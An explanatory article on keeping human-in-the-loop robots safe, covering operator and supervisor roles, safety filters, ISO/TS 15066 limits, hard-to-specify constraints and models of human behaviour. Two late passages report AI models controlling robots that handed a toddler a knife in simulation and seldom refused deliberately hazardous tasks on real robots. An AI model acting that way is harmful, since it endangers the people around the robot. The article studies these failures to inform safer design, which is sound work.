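# Human-in-the-loop safety for robots with uncertain dynamics and implicit constraints

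## What is a robot with a human in the loop, and what does keeping it safe involve?

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, motor-driven mechanism with some degree of autonomy that moves about, handles objects or positions them. The definition includes the robot's control system. A robot has a human in the loop when a person's decisions or movements affect what it does while it works or learns. Examples are a remotely driven arm and a self-driving car whose occupant can take the wheel. Keeping the robot safe means preventing outcomes such as a collision or a crushed hand for as long as the person and the robot work together.

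*Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) describes how engineers traditionally kept factory workers safe by confining the robot to a closed workplace and showing that the isolation was effective. This is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe. A robot meant to work with a person can't be isolated from them, and that person helps control the robot and can also be hurt by it.

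### The roles a person can have

*Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (Scholtz, 2002), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a common vocabulary for the human's role: supervisor, operator, mechanic, teammate or bystander. The important difference between roles for safety is intervention authority, which *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) defines as who or what may modify, reject or replace an action. Operators, supervisors, teachers and bystanders differ a good deal in their authority to intervene.

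An operator commands the robot directly. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a person wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the arms of a humanoid robot in front of two neighbouring safety switches and chose which one to work. A program checked each arm command against a model of the scene, built from the robot's head camera, and altered the command only when the tool would come within five centimetres of the other switch or the wall. In twelve rounds on the real robot, the operator reported working the chosen switch ten times, and the tool never actuated the wrong one. When a machine intervenes on a person's commands in this way, it is called an override. Automatic emergency braking is a simpler example, and carmakers now fit it to nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to IIHS's *Automakers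 meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

An incident from May 2016 shows why it matters who can move the controls. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" with growing urgency but could not move the student's controls. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System could, and it rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

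A supervisor watches a robot acting on its own and can take control. Scholtz compares the supervisor to a driving coach, who can pay less attention as the student improves and gives guidance only after noticing a possible problem. Scholtz's supervisor passes interventions on to the proper person, but in robot learning the same person usually watches and takes over. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check what robots do, describes a training method called HG-DAgger, in which a driver takes over from a learned driving program in unsafe states. In this kind of takeover, the person has authority over the machine. A program can also choose when the person takes over. Gao and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which calls for a person when a situation looks unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail. Its developers tested it with ten people who supervised simulated peg-insertion robots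 while doing a memory-card task.

A teacher changes what the robot will do later, often by taking control of it. With *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), a system for a robot arm and hand, a person can take over to rescue a failing attempt, or add small corrections while the learned program stays in charge. The system records the robot's observations and executed commands during these interventions, and the developers retrain the program on the recordings. Eder and colleagues point out that a teacher can steer the learning towards safe behaviour but is also exposed to the robot before its behaviour has settled. A safe demonstration also doesn't ensure a safe result. In a pendulum experiment they cite, the robot's hand moved quite differently from the demonstrator's because it gripped the pendulum differently and had a different structure. A safety assessment of the human's motion might not hold for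 the robot's.

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) defines a bystander as someone who shares the robot's space but not its task or goal. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) notes that bystanders give no commands, although their presence can change the robot's low-level actions. In speed and separation monitoring, a protective method for industrial robots that Gao and colleagues describe, the robot keeps a distance from people that allows for how fast both are moving, how long the robot needs to react and stop, and how uncertain the measurements are. The control system has no authority over the bystander and can change only the robot's own motion.

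People move between these roles, sometimes within seconds. A supervisor who takes over becomes an operator until they hand back control, and the change takes time. Gao and colleagues note that the robot needs a safe way to wait if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin allows.

### State, action and failure

Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines, describes all these arrangements with the same few terms. The example of a car driving straight at a wall can illustrate them.

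The *state* is a set of numbers sufficient to predict what happens next. For the car these are its distance d from the wall and its speed v. The *action*, or control input, is whatever the controller can set at each moment, here how hard to brake. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action from the state, for instance "brake fully once the wall is closer than 30 metres". The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. With x for the state, u for the action and t for the time step, engineers write

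x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

For the car, let u run from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking), and let b be the speed that full braking removes each second. In steps of one second, with metres and metres per second as units, a rough version of f is

d(t+1) = d(t) − v(t),

v(t+1) = v(t) − b·u(t), or zero if that would be negative.

Suppose the car is 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the driver brakes fully, and b is 8. The state, written as (distance, speed), goes from (50, 20) to (30, 12), then (18, 4) and finally (14, 0), so the car stops 14 metres short. One-second steps are far too coarse for a real controller and exaggerate the braking distance, but the calculation has the same form at any step length.

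The equation does not specify where u comes from. In the racing study in *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. The driver replaced the task policy, which pursues the goal without regard to safety, and u was the driver's command after a program had adjusted it where necessary. *Hand-in-the-Loop* uses a formula to combine a learned program's command with the person's input, with weights that set how much authority the person has over the robot's arm and over its hand.

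A *disturbance* is an influence on the next state that the controller neither chooses nor can predict exactly. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) count wind, motor wear and errors in the model itself as disturbances, and add the disturbance to the dynamics as a third variable. It is written w here, because d is already the distance, so the rule becomes x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)). Loose gravel under the tyres would be part of w. Hsu and colleagues observe that a large enough disturbance can account for any recorded history. A model that puts no limit on w rules out no outcome, so a useful safety claim has to come with a bound on w or with probabilities for its values.

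A *constraint* is a condition that the state must keep satisfying, and the *failure set* F contains the states that break it. Oh and colleagues define F through a safety margin g, a function that is negative exactly when the failure has happened:

F = {x : g(x) < 0}.

For the wall, g(x) is d. In the racing study, F contains the states in which the car has left the track or touched another vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart, where the margin is their separation minus 30 metres. When there are several constraints, g can be the smallest of their margins.

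Safety requires g(x(t)) to stay at or above zero at every step, not just on average. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies the same idea to people. It separates what people value, which a machine can treat as something to maximise, from their critical needs, and defines safety as the continued satisfaction of those needs at all times. A robot that is currently outside F may already be unsafe. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not failed yet, but it is already in the unsafe set, the states from which failure can no longer be avoided.

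### What may be unknown

The car that stopped 14 metres short of the wall had good brakes on a dry road. If the road were icy, so that full braking removed only 2 metres per second each second, the same braking would take the state from (50, 20) to (30, 18), then (12, 16), then (−4, 14), where the negative distance means the car has hit the wall. The constraint is fully known, because the wall's position is known, but b, a part of the dynamics, is not. The car could learn b by braking for one second and reading the speedometer, which would show 18 instead of the 12 expected on a dry road, but it would use up 20 of its 50 metres in that second.

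Suppose engineers have measured the brakes precisely and the road is dry, but a passenger dislikes being driven close to walls. The margin becomes g(x) = d − c, where c is the smallest distance the passenger accepts, and nobody has written c down. The stop at 14 metres is fine for a passenger who wants 10 metres but a failure for one who wants 20. A constant c may also be the wrong thing to look for, because the acceptable distance may grow with speed, or the passenger may mind late braking more than closeness. The passenger's rule is an implicit constraint because the passenger can say "too close" when it happens but has probably never thought of it as a formula. More brake tests won't reveal this rule, so the evidence has to come from the passenger.

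A *safety filter* is a program that checks each action proposed by a person or another program before it reaches the machine, and changes the action if it would lead towards failure. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the filter's first aim is to keep the system within its constraints, and its second is to stay as close as possible to the proposed action.

The F-16's ground-avoidance system and the program that protected the neighbouring electrical switch are both safety filters. The latter uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. To judge where an action leads, a filter needs approximations of both f and g. A filter designed for dry roads would let a driver on ice carry on for too long. A filter that accounted only for the wall would let the car stop with its bumper a metre away, regardless of how the passenger felt.

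### Where the difficulties meet

A safety filter for a robot with a human in the loop must also account for the person's behaviour. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that a machine will always be uncertain about a person's internal state, and therefore about what the person will do next, so they want safety to hold for any conceivable human behaviour. Human supervision is also imperfect. In the experiments of *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control of robots watched simulated robots learn three tasks and intervened when they thought it necessary. They tended to intervene when progress stalled, which does not necessarily indicate danger. By the researchers' reference measure of action quality, the human's action was better than the robot's in between 52 and 70 per cent of corrections.

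Uncertain dynamics make predictions of where an action leads less reliable. Hobbs and colleagues warn that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the deviation is significant. Oh and colleagues treated the equations of a racing simulator as unavailable, so their program had to learn from the results of driving.

Because the constraint is implicit, the filter has no complete description of what to prevent. The danger of metal in a microwave oven is obvious once somebody mentions it, but Bajcsy and Fisac use it as an example of safety constraints that are hard to list exhaustively by hand.

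These difficulties would be easier to handle one at a time, but an intervention may not show which one prompted it. Suppose a supervisor riding in the car takes over and brakes at 40 metres. The road may have looked icy, the supervisor may have wanted more room than the car was going to leave, or something at the roadside may have startled them. The recording shows the same distance, speed and braking in every case, and a robot that knows neither b nor c has to learn what it can about both from that recording.

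## Why is it hard to write the safety requirement down?

Some safety requirements are easy to write as a formula. For the car and the wall, the margin was g(x) = d, which engineers call a signed distance because it turns negative once the car is past the wall's surface. For a speed limit, the margin is g(x) = v_max − v, where v_max is the highest permitted speed. Force limits work the same way. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, give the example "do not exceed 5 N on cable", which engineers can turn into a limit on the measured contact force of 5 N, about the weight of half a kilogram. They add that a practical limit also has to bound how quickly the force rises, since a brief impact can cause damage or injury, just as a sustained push can.

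Other requirements concern the order of events. Engineers write these in temporal logic, a notation for statements about whole sequences of states. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* takes its examples from aircraft control, where the aircraft must never be in take-off mode and landing mode at once and must at some point reach cruising altitude:

always not (take-off mode and landing mode),

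eventually (cruising altitude).

A program can check rules like these against a model of the aircraft before it flies, or against its behaviour in flight.

### What the industrial standards specify

Factories already use written requirements of this kind. The current ones for industrial robots are in the two parts of ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Part 1 treats the robot as a partly completed machine. It covers functions that monitor speed and limit stopping time and stopping distance, and includes a binding annex on how to measure both stopping values. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding machinery. Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot", because ISO holds that only an application can be validated as collaborative.

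Most of the requirements for people and robots working close together come from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), better known as ISO/TS 15066, which ISO has largely absorbed into the 2025 edition. They include speed and separation monitoring, for which Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give the formula for the smallest permitted distance between person and robot:

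S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h and S_r are the distances that the person and the robot cover while the system reacts, and S_s is the distance the robot needs to stop. C allows for how far someone can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects them. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in locating the person and the robot. If the system can't measure the person's speed, it must assume 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 metres per second when the person is within half a metre. At 1.6 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, S_h is 48 centimetres.

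Power and force limiting lets a robot touch a worker but restricts the force and pressure of the contact. According to *A Virtual Pressure and Force Sensor for Safety Evaluation*, ISO/TS 15066 lists force and pressure limits for 29 parts of the body, with separate values for a passing bump and for a body part that the robot has trapped. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* reports that these limits correspond to the onset of pain. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, explains how to apply them, although it still relies on editions of the standards from before 2025. Assessors work out where the robot might touch a worker, measure the force and pressure of each contact, and compare them with the limits for that part of the body. They must prevent any contact with the face, temples and throat.

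In the 2025 edition, the annex on separation distances is binding, while the one on contact limits only offers guidance. The ISO standard as a whole assumes an industrial workplace with working adults and no general public. It excludes household products, service robots that the public can reach, and inherently dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

### Failures that the robot's measurements leave out

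A robot arm usually measures the angles and speeds of its joints. Suppose the state x contains only these measurements, and the requirement is not to spill a cup of coffee. Two arms can pass through the same x while the coffee lies flat in one cup and slops over the rim of the other, because the second arm jerked a moment earlier. No function g(x) can be positive for the first arm and negative for the second, so the failure set cannot be expressed in terms of x.

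*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fixed arm had to make an emergency stop while carrying water. A controller that ignored the liquid stopped the arm in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A controller that accounted for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees. A safety requirement that limited only stopping time would have favoured the stop that spilled the water.

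The fix in that test was to add the liquid to the model, which is feasible for water in a known container but much less so for an open bag of sweets. Sometimes the missing quantity is simple but the robot has no sensor for it. Tsai and colleagues point out that a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one, so a robot may be able to grasp the glass and hand it over without being able to tell that it will burn someone. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest for robot-control programs in simulated homes, the programs receive colour images, depth and the robot's own joint readings, but not the object temperatures that the simulator tracks.

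Sensors may not be enough to detect a failure that depends on what a person could have done. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* describes rehabilitation robots that must keep a patient upright while interfering as little as possible, because too much help reduces the benefit of the therapy. How much help is too much depends on what the patient could have managed alone, which can't be determined from the positions and speeds of the patient and robot.

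### Thresholds that depend on convention

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use tailgating as their example of a failure set that is hard to specify formally, even though a car can easily measure its speed v and the distance d to the car in front. They note that examples of acceptable driving are easier to produce.

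Driving instructors often teach a two-second gap, which gives

g(x) = d − 2v.

At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), the required gap is 60 metres. Suppose a driver is keeping that distance when another car cuts in 25 metres ahead. The margin immediately drops from 0 to −35, and the driver is in the failure set without having done anything. A safety filter that must keep g at or above zero has no permitted action, because braking cannot make up the 35-metre shortfall instantly. Braking as hard as possible would shorten the violation, but it would put whoever is behind at some risk.

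The obvious repair is to give the driver time to recover. A driver who eases off to 28 metres per second needs a gap of only 56 metres, and if the other car continues at 30, the gap grows by 2 metres every second. Covering the missing 31 metres takes about 16 seconds, so 20 seconds seems a fair allowance:

always (if d < 2v, then within 20 seconds d ≥ 2v).

This version lets a driver creep up to 40 metres and drift back repeatedly, as long as each round takes less than 20 seconds. Preventing this means applying the allowance only when somebody else has shortened the gap, but d and v don't show who shortened it. Two drivers could both be travelling at 30 metres per second with 25 metres in front of them, one after creeping up and the other after a car cut in. The rule now requires a record of who moved, and a definition of cutting in that covers a car straddling the lane marking.

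The two-second formula needs more exceptions. At a standstill it requires no gap, so it needs a minimum distance. On ice, two seconds is too short. A driver 25 metres behind a car that is pulling away at 35 metres per second violates the formula, but few people would call that tailgating. Someone about to overtake may briefly follow more closely before changing lanes. In dense traffic, other cars move into a 60-metre gap, and a driver who restores it each time keeps falling back. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* describes a similar problem with joining a motorway, where the safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which is unreasonable on a busy road.

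If both cars can brake equally hard and the driver behind takes one second to react, that driver needs at least 30 metres at this speed, so the 25-metre gap is dangerous whoever caused it. But physics doesn't determine the 20-second allowance, or how long a driver may close up before overtaking. "Do not tailgate" combines a physical margin with a judgement about conduct, and it is hard to represent both with a single g. No rule for the following driver can stop someone else from pulling into the gap, so the requirement also depends on assumptions about what other people will do.

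Comfort thresholds, such as the distance from the wall that the passenger would accept, also depend on more than physics. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* argues that people must perceive a robot as safe, which may require a considerably larger margin than avoiding injury does. It adds that there is no model of a "typical" human, and that people grow less cautious with machines they know well and leave less room around obstacles. Someone's preferred margin, measured in the first week, might be wrong a few months later.

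### Hazards that nobody can list in full

Tsai and colleagues give the example of a household robot asked to move a desk lamp. The lamp's cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The arm can keep well clear of the pitcher, as a collision rule requires, and still drag it to the floor by lifting the lamp. An engineer could add a rule about cords after this accident, but the hazard came from a relation between two ordinary objects, and a home has many such relations. A hundred objects form 4,950 pairs, and the hazard can also depend on whether an object is full, hot or dirty.

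Industry has the same difficulty. ISO states in Part 2 that it cannot list all the significant hazards of robot applications because they are too varied. It contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. A robot that handles a knife can respect a force limit for blunt contact and still cut someone. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots, who asks whether a force-limited robot with a knife is an acceptable collaborative application.

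Factories deal with this by assessing each installation separately. OSHA recommends a separate risk assessment even for installations with identical equipment, since one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway. Eder and colleagues observe that this approach requires the hardware, surroundings and task to be final before the robot starts work, and assumes that experts can predict every hazardous condition. They consider this at odds with robots that workers teach new tasks on the spot. A household robot that takes requests all day poses much the same problem.

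One response is to let a program extend the list. Tsai and colleagues describe a filter that derives constraints from the meaning of a scene and restricts an arm differently when it carries a cup of water than when it carries a dry sponge. In a kitchen, the filter stopped the arm from putting a spray can on a stove. It can cover far more combinations than an engineer could write out, but it would have saved the pitcher only if it had identified the cord.

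### Rules that rest on uncertain facts

Suppose engineers have settled on a precise rule for carrying drinks:

always (if the cup is full, tilt it by less than 10 degrees).

Suppose the rule is "if the cup is full, its tilt must stay small." The robot can measure the tilt, but it has to judge from a camera image whether the cup is full. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. If the robot mistakes a full cup for an empty one, a program checking the rule would therefore report no violation at any tilt, even if the coffee spilled.

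CORE, a navigation system that Tsai and colleagues discuss, infers safety rules from camera images and keeps the robot within the resulting boundaries. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, all the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. Thirty trials are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably, but they indicate where the errors arose.

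A larger set of tests, on a simulated robot, gave a similar result. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first by describing each scenario in writing and then by having the models control the robot in it. The models nearly always responded safely to the descriptions but did much worse when controlling the robot, often because they failed to understand their surroundings. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this figure is weak evidence of how often it would happen in a home. But the gap between the two versions suggests that writing the rule out more fully would not have been enough.

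Facts about the past can be just as uncertain. In a thought experiment from Tsai and colleagues, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth shows no paint, and the robot's task record may read "cleaned" although the rinsing never finished. A temporal rule such as "no contact with a clean surface until the tool is clean" is easy to write, but a real robot would have to find out the facts needed to check it. *SafeManip*, a set of tests that includes a similar rule, takes those facts from a simulator.

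Treating every doubtful cup as full would avoid most spills, but the robot would carry empty cups slowly. If it relies on its judgement instead, even small error rates add up. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate that a machine that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

### Attempts to state an open-ended requirement

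Rachman and colleagues argue that people must be able to predict what a robot will do before they can use it, so they treat reliability as a core need. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't specify which outcomes the robot must avoid. Tsai and colleagues try to specify them. They define *open-world safety* as a robot's ability to keep meeting specified safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, including when it can't complete its task. They limit these requirements to preventing physical harm to people, animals, property and the robot itself.

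Tsai and colleagues propose separating the outcome from the constraints that protect it. The lasting requirement might be "do not spill the drink onto a person or an animal". The robot would derive constraints from the current scene, such as keeping a wider path around a dog, and revise them when the scene changes. *Protection validity* means that the current constraints still express the requirement, and *protection viability* means that the robot can still satisfy them. If the robot can't see whether a lamp's cord runs through a pitcher's handle, it should look from another angle or ask before moving the lamp. A warning label or a guest's request could inform the robot, but neither could cancel a restriction the homeowner had set.

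Replacing many rules about cords, cups and cloths with one outcome gives the robot a shorter list to start from. The difficulty is then in deriving constraints from that outcome, because the robot has to recognise the relevant facts. Tsai and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they propose testing this step with pairs of trials in which the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same and only the routing of the cord changes. A robot that leaves the lamp alone and keeps the pitcher upright would fail the task but pass the safety test. Tsai and colleagues also assume that no other part of the robot can bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot has enough information, time and control to act safely.

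Developers could instead rely on a general-purpose AI model to refuse dangerous requests. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test in which researchers gave three AI systems control of real two-armed robots and asked them to do five deliberately hazardous tasks. In 300 trials, the researchers recorded 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. The robots didn't necessarily succeed in doing harm when the model didn't refuse, but Popular AI still concludes that refusals are a weak barrier and that the robot needs its own limits.

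### The case for explicit rules

An outsider can check whether a robot obeys an explicit limit without knowing how its software works. OSHA gives a maximum speed of 250 millimetres per second for a robot under manual control with a worker inside the guarded area, and anyone with suitable equipment can measure the robot's speed. OSHA also says employers should know which hazard each protective measure addresses, and should keep records of the risk assessment and contact tests for later reviews. After an accident, investigators can use those records to find out whether the limit was wrong or the robot exceeded it.

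Formal rules also allow exhaustive checks. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* describes methods that explore every behaviour of a model and either confirm that it meets the rule or produce a counterexample. Such a check would not flag the driver who creeps up and drifts back, because that behaviour satisfies the rule as written, but a reader can find the loophole by studying the formula and see which clause to change. Writing the model also forces engineers to state their assumptions about the person and the surroundings, so that others can judge when the guarantee stops applying. Eder and colleagues suggest doing part of the checking while the robot is working, because a monitor then has to examine only the robot's actual behaviour, though somebody still has to encode the requirement in advance.

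A robot system is harder to certify when it includes a learned component. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to locate a worker's body parts, and adjusted a robot arm's speed according to its distance from them and the relevant contact limits. This shortened the work cycle by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment, but they state that their system is not certified or ready for deployment. The applicable standards require evidence about worst-case response times and hardware faults as well as good average performance.

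The output of a learned constraint may also have no physical meaning. Yang and Sibai trained a network to give each state a score, and counted states above a chosen cut-off as unsafe. The cut-off was 0.6 for two of their four simulated systems, 0.4 for another and 0.3 for the last. An inspector can compare a 60-metre gap with the road, but a score of 0.4 doesn't correspond to anything on it. Yang and Sibai note that neural networks scale to larger problems than exact methods but don't guarantee correctness. They could still check their results, because they had written the true safety conditions for the four systems themselves. An inspector checking a learned constraint on tailgating would have no such formula and would have to rely on people's judgements of particular cases.

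## What should the requirement assume about the person?

"The robot never hits anyone" has no definite meaning until somebody says which human actions it must hold against. An arm that has stopped can't prevent a person from running into it. To include the person in the dynamics, write u_R for the robot's action and u_H for the person's:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t)).

The safety requirement then becomes

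g(x(t)) ≥ 0 at every step t, for every allowed sequence of human actions.

It is difficult to decide which human actions count as "allowed". Some designers include every physically possible action, others include only actions that are likely under a learned model, and others include only the actions of someone who takes reasonable steps to avoid an accident. When a person and a program share control of one machine, some designers assume that the operator will keep giving the current command.

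A road crossing without traffic lights shows how much the choice matters. A robot car stopped at the line needs four seconds to drive across the other road. A person is approaching on that road at 10 m/s, in a car that can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s². The designer has to decide how far away the person's car must be before the robot may pull out. At constant speed, the person's car would cover 40 metres in the four seconds.

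### Any physically possible action

In the worst-case version, u_H(t) can be anything in U_H, the set of all actions the person could physically take. This comes closest to what Bajcsy and Fisac want, safety under any conceivable human behaviour. The approaching driver might accelerate as hard as the car allows and cover 10·4 + ½·3·4² = 64 metres. The robot therefore has to wait for a gap of more than 64 metres, which could take a long time on a busy road.

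Even waiting doesn't strictly satisfy the requirement, because a driver can steer into a stationary car. To make the requirement achievable, the designer has to assume that drivers stay in their lane. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) argues that guaranteeing safety against an adversarial human would be impossible or make the robot perform much worse. *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty for robot arms as the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot has nowhere to move because it assumes the person could be anywhere around it next.

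A worst-case guarantee covers careless and malicious drivers as well as careful ones. It fails only when the assumed limit on what drivers can do is wrong. A car that gains 5 metres per second each second would cover 80 metres in the four seconds, and would hit a robot that had allowed for 64. The industrial separation formula has a similar weakness, because it uses an assumed speed when the system can't measure a person's actual speed, and people can run faster than that.

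### Actions that a model finds likely

An obvious relaxation is to ignore actions that people hardly ever take. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) does this with a probability threshold:

allowed actions = {u_H : p(u_H | x) ≥ p_min}.

The method excludes every action whose probability is below the threshold and treats the rest as equally possible, so the robot still prepares for the worst of them. As the robot observes the person, the probabilities change, and so does the set of actions it prepares for.

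The probabilities have to come from a model of how people choose. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) uses the common "noisily rational" model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value to the person. If slowing down is worth 3 units more than speeding up, it is about 20 (e³) times as likely. If those are the only two options, speeding up has a probability of just under 5 per cent, so a 5 per cent threshold would exclude it.

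Suppose accelerations of up to 1 metre per second squared are likely under the model at the crossing. The robot may then pull out when the car is more than 48 metres away. A driver 50 metres away who accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, hoping to get through first, reaches the crossing after 3.7 seconds, while the robot is still in it.

*Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior* (2019) makes the choice of cut-off more gradual. Its algorithm learns bounds on the person's likely inputs and widens them by increasing margins, which gives nested sets of places the person could reach. At the crossing, a margin that raised the assumed acceleration to 2 would increase the required gap to 56 metres, and one that raised it to 3 would increase the gap to 64 metres, which is the worst-case gap.

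A guarantee of this kind fails for people who behave differently from those in the data. Inala and colleagues point out that people in a laboratory may not act like people on a street, and that even the best learned models make errors. Hu and Fisac's planner tries to infer what sort of person it is dealing with. In their motorway example, a driver makes room for a merging robot when focused but not when distracted. The planner estimates how distracted the driver is from how the car moves, and it considers what the driver's response to each possible robot action would reveal. A robot at the crossing might edge forward to see whether the approaching car slows down. This works less well with drivers who respond little to the robot for other reasons, such as a preference for a particular lane.

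### Allowing a harmless impact

A robot that helps someone put on a jacket has to keep the armhole close to the arm, so even a moderate safety margin can make the task impossible. Li and colleagues predict likely movements, but they also change what counts as a failure. Their requirement is satisfied if the robot doesn't touch the person or if the impact is harmless. They judge an impact by

Ω = (1 + e) · |v_R − v_H| / (1/m_R + 1/m_H),

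where v_R and v_H are the velocities of the robot and the person's hand, and m_R and m_H are their masses. The number e describes the rebound, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfectly elastic collision. If a 4-kilogram robot part meets a 1-kilogram hand at a relative speed of half a metre per second, Ω is 0.4 without rebound and 0.8 with full rebound. Both are below the limit of 1 that Li and colleagues used for dressing. Ω is an impulse, so this limit can't simply replace the force and pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066.

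The system learns from examples how the hand moves, given its position and the robot's. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It then calculates two ellipsoids for each coming step, one that should contain the hand's position and one that should contain its velocity. The planner looks for a path on which the robot is always either outside the position ellipsoid or moving slowly enough relative to every velocity in the velocity ellipsoid. The path must end with the robot at rest. If the planner can't find a new path at the next step, the robot follows the old one to its end and stays there.

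The formal guarantee is

P(safe at every step) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted probability of failure over the whole time the robot operates. A separate guarantee for each step would be much weaker. With a 99.9 per cent chance of safety at each step and independent errors, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely would be about 37 per cent.

To prove their guarantee, Li and colleagues assume that the hand's movement is a fixed, smooth function of where the hand and the robot are, even during contact. They also assume that the person stays safe once the robot has stopped. The guarantee could fail if someone jerks their arm away in surprise or responds differently to the same situation on two occasions.

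In simulation, Li and colleagues tested 15 human behaviours, including moving towards the robot and moving away from it, and recorded no unsafe collisions in 30 trials per condition. A planner that had to avoid all contact was equally safe but needed significantly more steps to reach the goal.

The dressing test involved one person, and the model assumed she would keep her elbow straight. When the robot had to stay within 8 centimetres of her arm, it finished in 29.30 seconds if harmless impacts were allowed and 223.52 seconds if not. With 9 centimetres, the times were 22.57 and 25.78 seconds, so the benefit of allowing impacts depended heavily on how tight the armhole was. In both sets of tests, Li and colleagues replaced the theoretical width of the uncertainty margins with a fixed value so that the robot could complete its tasks. The results therefore support the method in practice but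 don't test the proven guarantee.

### Monitoring an uncertain forecast

A forecast can also be used to give warnings. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks whether an uncertain prediction satisfies temporal-logic rules. The main example is an automatic insulin pump, where the uncertainty comes from the patient's eating and metabolism. A neural network forecasts the patient's blood glucose 30 times, with some of its connections randomly switched off each time, and the monitor calculates a 95 per cent band from the spread of the forecasts.

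One of the rules is

always (glucose > 70 mg/dL).

If the band at some future moment runs from 60 to 80, the margin lies between −10 and +10. If it later runs from 40 to 65, the margin lies between −30 and −5. For an "always" rule, the monitor takes the smallest value at each end, which gives −30 to −5 for the whole forecast. Since even the better end is negative, every path within the band breaks the rule. An interval from −10 to +10 would mean that some paths break it and others don't. The controller reduces the background insulin when the worse end falls to zero or below, and stops it when the forecast could drop below 50.

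Dong and colleagues tested the monitor on 30 simulated patients and compared it with one that checked only the average forecast. Their monitor lengthened the average warning of a dangerous glucose level from 1.2 to 23.0 minutes for adults, from 9.2 to 23.1 for adolescents and from 10.6 to 18.7 for children. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with false alarms and missed violations, rose from 0.54 to 0.93 for adults but fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for adolescents, whose glucose varied more. Over seven simulated days, the adaptive controller increased the share of time that adults spent in the healthy range from 90.9 to 96.3 per cent. Dangerous episodes became less frequent in all three groups, but the reduction was statistically significant only for adults.

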